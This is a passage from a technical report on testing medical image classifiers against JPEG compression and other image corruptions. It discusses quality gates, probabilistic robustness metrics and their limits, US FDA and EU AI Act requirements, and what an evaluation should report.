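A gate trained on general image quality can easily miss a lost speck. It usually learns from people's ratings of blur, noise and visible blocks, and it has no original to compare with. If JPEG erases a speck from a patch of breast tissue, the patch looks like healthy tissue, as most patches do. The gate may well detect the blocks at Q 10. But Flint's physicians couldn't reliably tell Q 50, which can erase a faint speck, from Q 100, so a gate that matches their judgement would accept Q 50 files. Many gates also shrink the image first, which removes the specks from both good and bad files.

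A better gate for this purpose would check how the file was made as well as how it looks. It could accept only JPEG files whose quantisation table and dimensions match settings at which a reader study found that microcalcifications were still visible, although it would still miss damage from earlier rounds of compression. It could also decide separately for each type of finding, letting the classifier report large masses but not microcalcifications.

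### Probabilistic robustness

A patient's image might reach the classifier in many slightly different versions, depending on the software and settings along the way. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the classifier gets a randomly chosen version right. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it for an image x with label y as

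R(x, γ) = E[ 1{f(x + δ) = y} ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here f is the classifier and δ is a random change to the pixels, no larger than γ, drawn from a distribution the evaluator chooses. The expression in braces equals 1 when the prediction matches the label and 0 otherwise, and E is its average over the random changes. If the classifier is right on 970 of 1,000 randomly changed versions of a mammogram, its estimated robustness for that mammogram is 0.97.

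Worst-case tests instead search for the most harmful change within the same limit. A classifier that is right on 970 versions and wrong on 30 fails such a test, because one failure is enough. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that worst-case tests suit security, where an attacker looks for the weak point, and that the probability of failure is more useful where nobody is attacking. JPEG compression in a hospital involves no attacker, so the probability of failure is the more useful measure here.

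Zhang and colleagues tested two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. The six corruptions they used were defocus, motion blur, pixelation, and changes in staining, colour saturation and brightness. They didn't include JPEG compression or state how strong the corruptions were.

ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean images. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 both had a probabilistic robustness of only about 40% under motion blur. Under defocus, it was 66% for ResNet-18 and 72% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust. Zhang and colleagues describe both networks as relatively robust to pixelation and to changes in staining and saturation, although the networks' score of 77% under saturation changes was well below ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images.

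The result for pixelation may not hold for clinical images. PathMNIST's standard images are 28×28 pixels, shrunk from patches of 224×224. If the experiment used them, each pixel covered an 8×8 square of the original patch before the test began. Sorting tissue into nine broad types also depends much less on fine detail than finding a speck does.

Probabilistic robustness, like the measure behind ImageNet-C, compares every prediction with the original label y, so it assumes that y is still correct for the altered image. Zhao gives an earlier version that compares each prediction with f(x), the classifier's prediction on the original image. Averaged over a test set, this version equals one minus the expected flip rate. It doesn't need a label, but it still assumes that the prediction should stay the same, and a model that predicts "cancer" for every image scores a perfect 1.

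Limiting the size of the change to γ does not solve this, because a small change in the pixels can remove a finding. Size is often measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, which has the same weakness as PSNR. Under this measure, a limit that allows a whole mammogram to brighten by one grey level also allows the five bright specks from the earlier example to disappear.

Another measure is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of 8 grey levels would protect those specks, but not specks fainter than 8 levels. It would also rule out realistic pixelation, which dimmed the lone speck in the worked example by 60 levels.

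It is better to score the model separately on images whose labels experts could still support and on those whose labels they could not. Suppose a model is right on 785 of 1,000 corrupted images, a robustness of 78.5%. If experts could read 700 of the images and the model was right on 665 of those, its robustness on readable images is 95%. It was right on 120 of the other 300, or 40%. Better training is more likely to raise the score on the readable images than on the unreadable ones.

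Averages can also hide which patients are at risk. A robustness of 90% could mean that every image fails in a tenth of its versions, or that a tenth of the images fail in all of their versions. Compression that reliably erased one kind of lesion would probably produce the second pattern. Evaluators should therefore publish the distribution of robustness across images as well as the mean.

The test protocol comes from *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of improving robustness across 229 trained models. Training on worst-case changes improved both kinds of robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images. None of its seven datasets was medical.

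*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) included JPEG compression when it tested a small medical network at increasing severity levels, and found that the network stayed competitive with others. But comparing networks can't show whether the degraded images still contained enough evidence for any of them to answer.

### What US and EU rules ask for

The main US document is the FDA's 2025 draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends that developers describe the inputs their software accepts, test it on data that represent the intended patients and equipment, and plan how to monitor it in use. A developer whose software will receive compressed images would have good reason to include them in those tests, but the draft sets no compression limit or pass mark. It was still a nonbinding draft in July 2026, and the FDA has placed the final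 version on its B-list of lower-priority guidance.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It doesn't define "appropriate" for compressed images. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a well-designed refusal could plausibly count towards compliance.

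*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed these duties. They now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act planned, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) first lists an earlier date, 2 December 2027, but that date is for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

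Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, reports that the political agreement of May 2026 kept medical devices under the Act's high-risk rules, which had been uncertain during the negotiations. The rules cover AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The amendment lets the European Commission limit particular duties where medical device law already gives equal protection, so the exact requirements for 2028 could still change.

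### What an evaluation should report

Neither set of rules specifies how to test compression, so the evaluator has to describe the test in enough detail for others to repeat and judge it.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Program and version, handling of colour, and any earlier compression |
| Settings | Q and the quantisation table, or the target for JPEG 2000; the resulting compression ratio; for pixelation, the size of the squares and whether the software averaged pixels or kept one |
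| Image size | Pixels and millimetres per pixel, both when the software compressed the image and when the model received it |
| Results by finding | Sensitivity, specificity and squared error, with confidence intervals, separately for small and large findings |
| Flip rate | Changes in each direction, separately for images on which experts were stable and those on which they weren't |
| Expert agreement | Raw counts and kappa on originals, repeat readings and corrupted images, and agreement with the outcome |
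| Excluded and refused images | How many, who or what rejected them, how many showed disease, and the model's answers on them where it gave any |

The most useful addition is a file that lists, for each image at each setting, every expert's reading, the probability the model gave and the outcome. Readers who prefer another way of scoring the doubtful images could then apply it.
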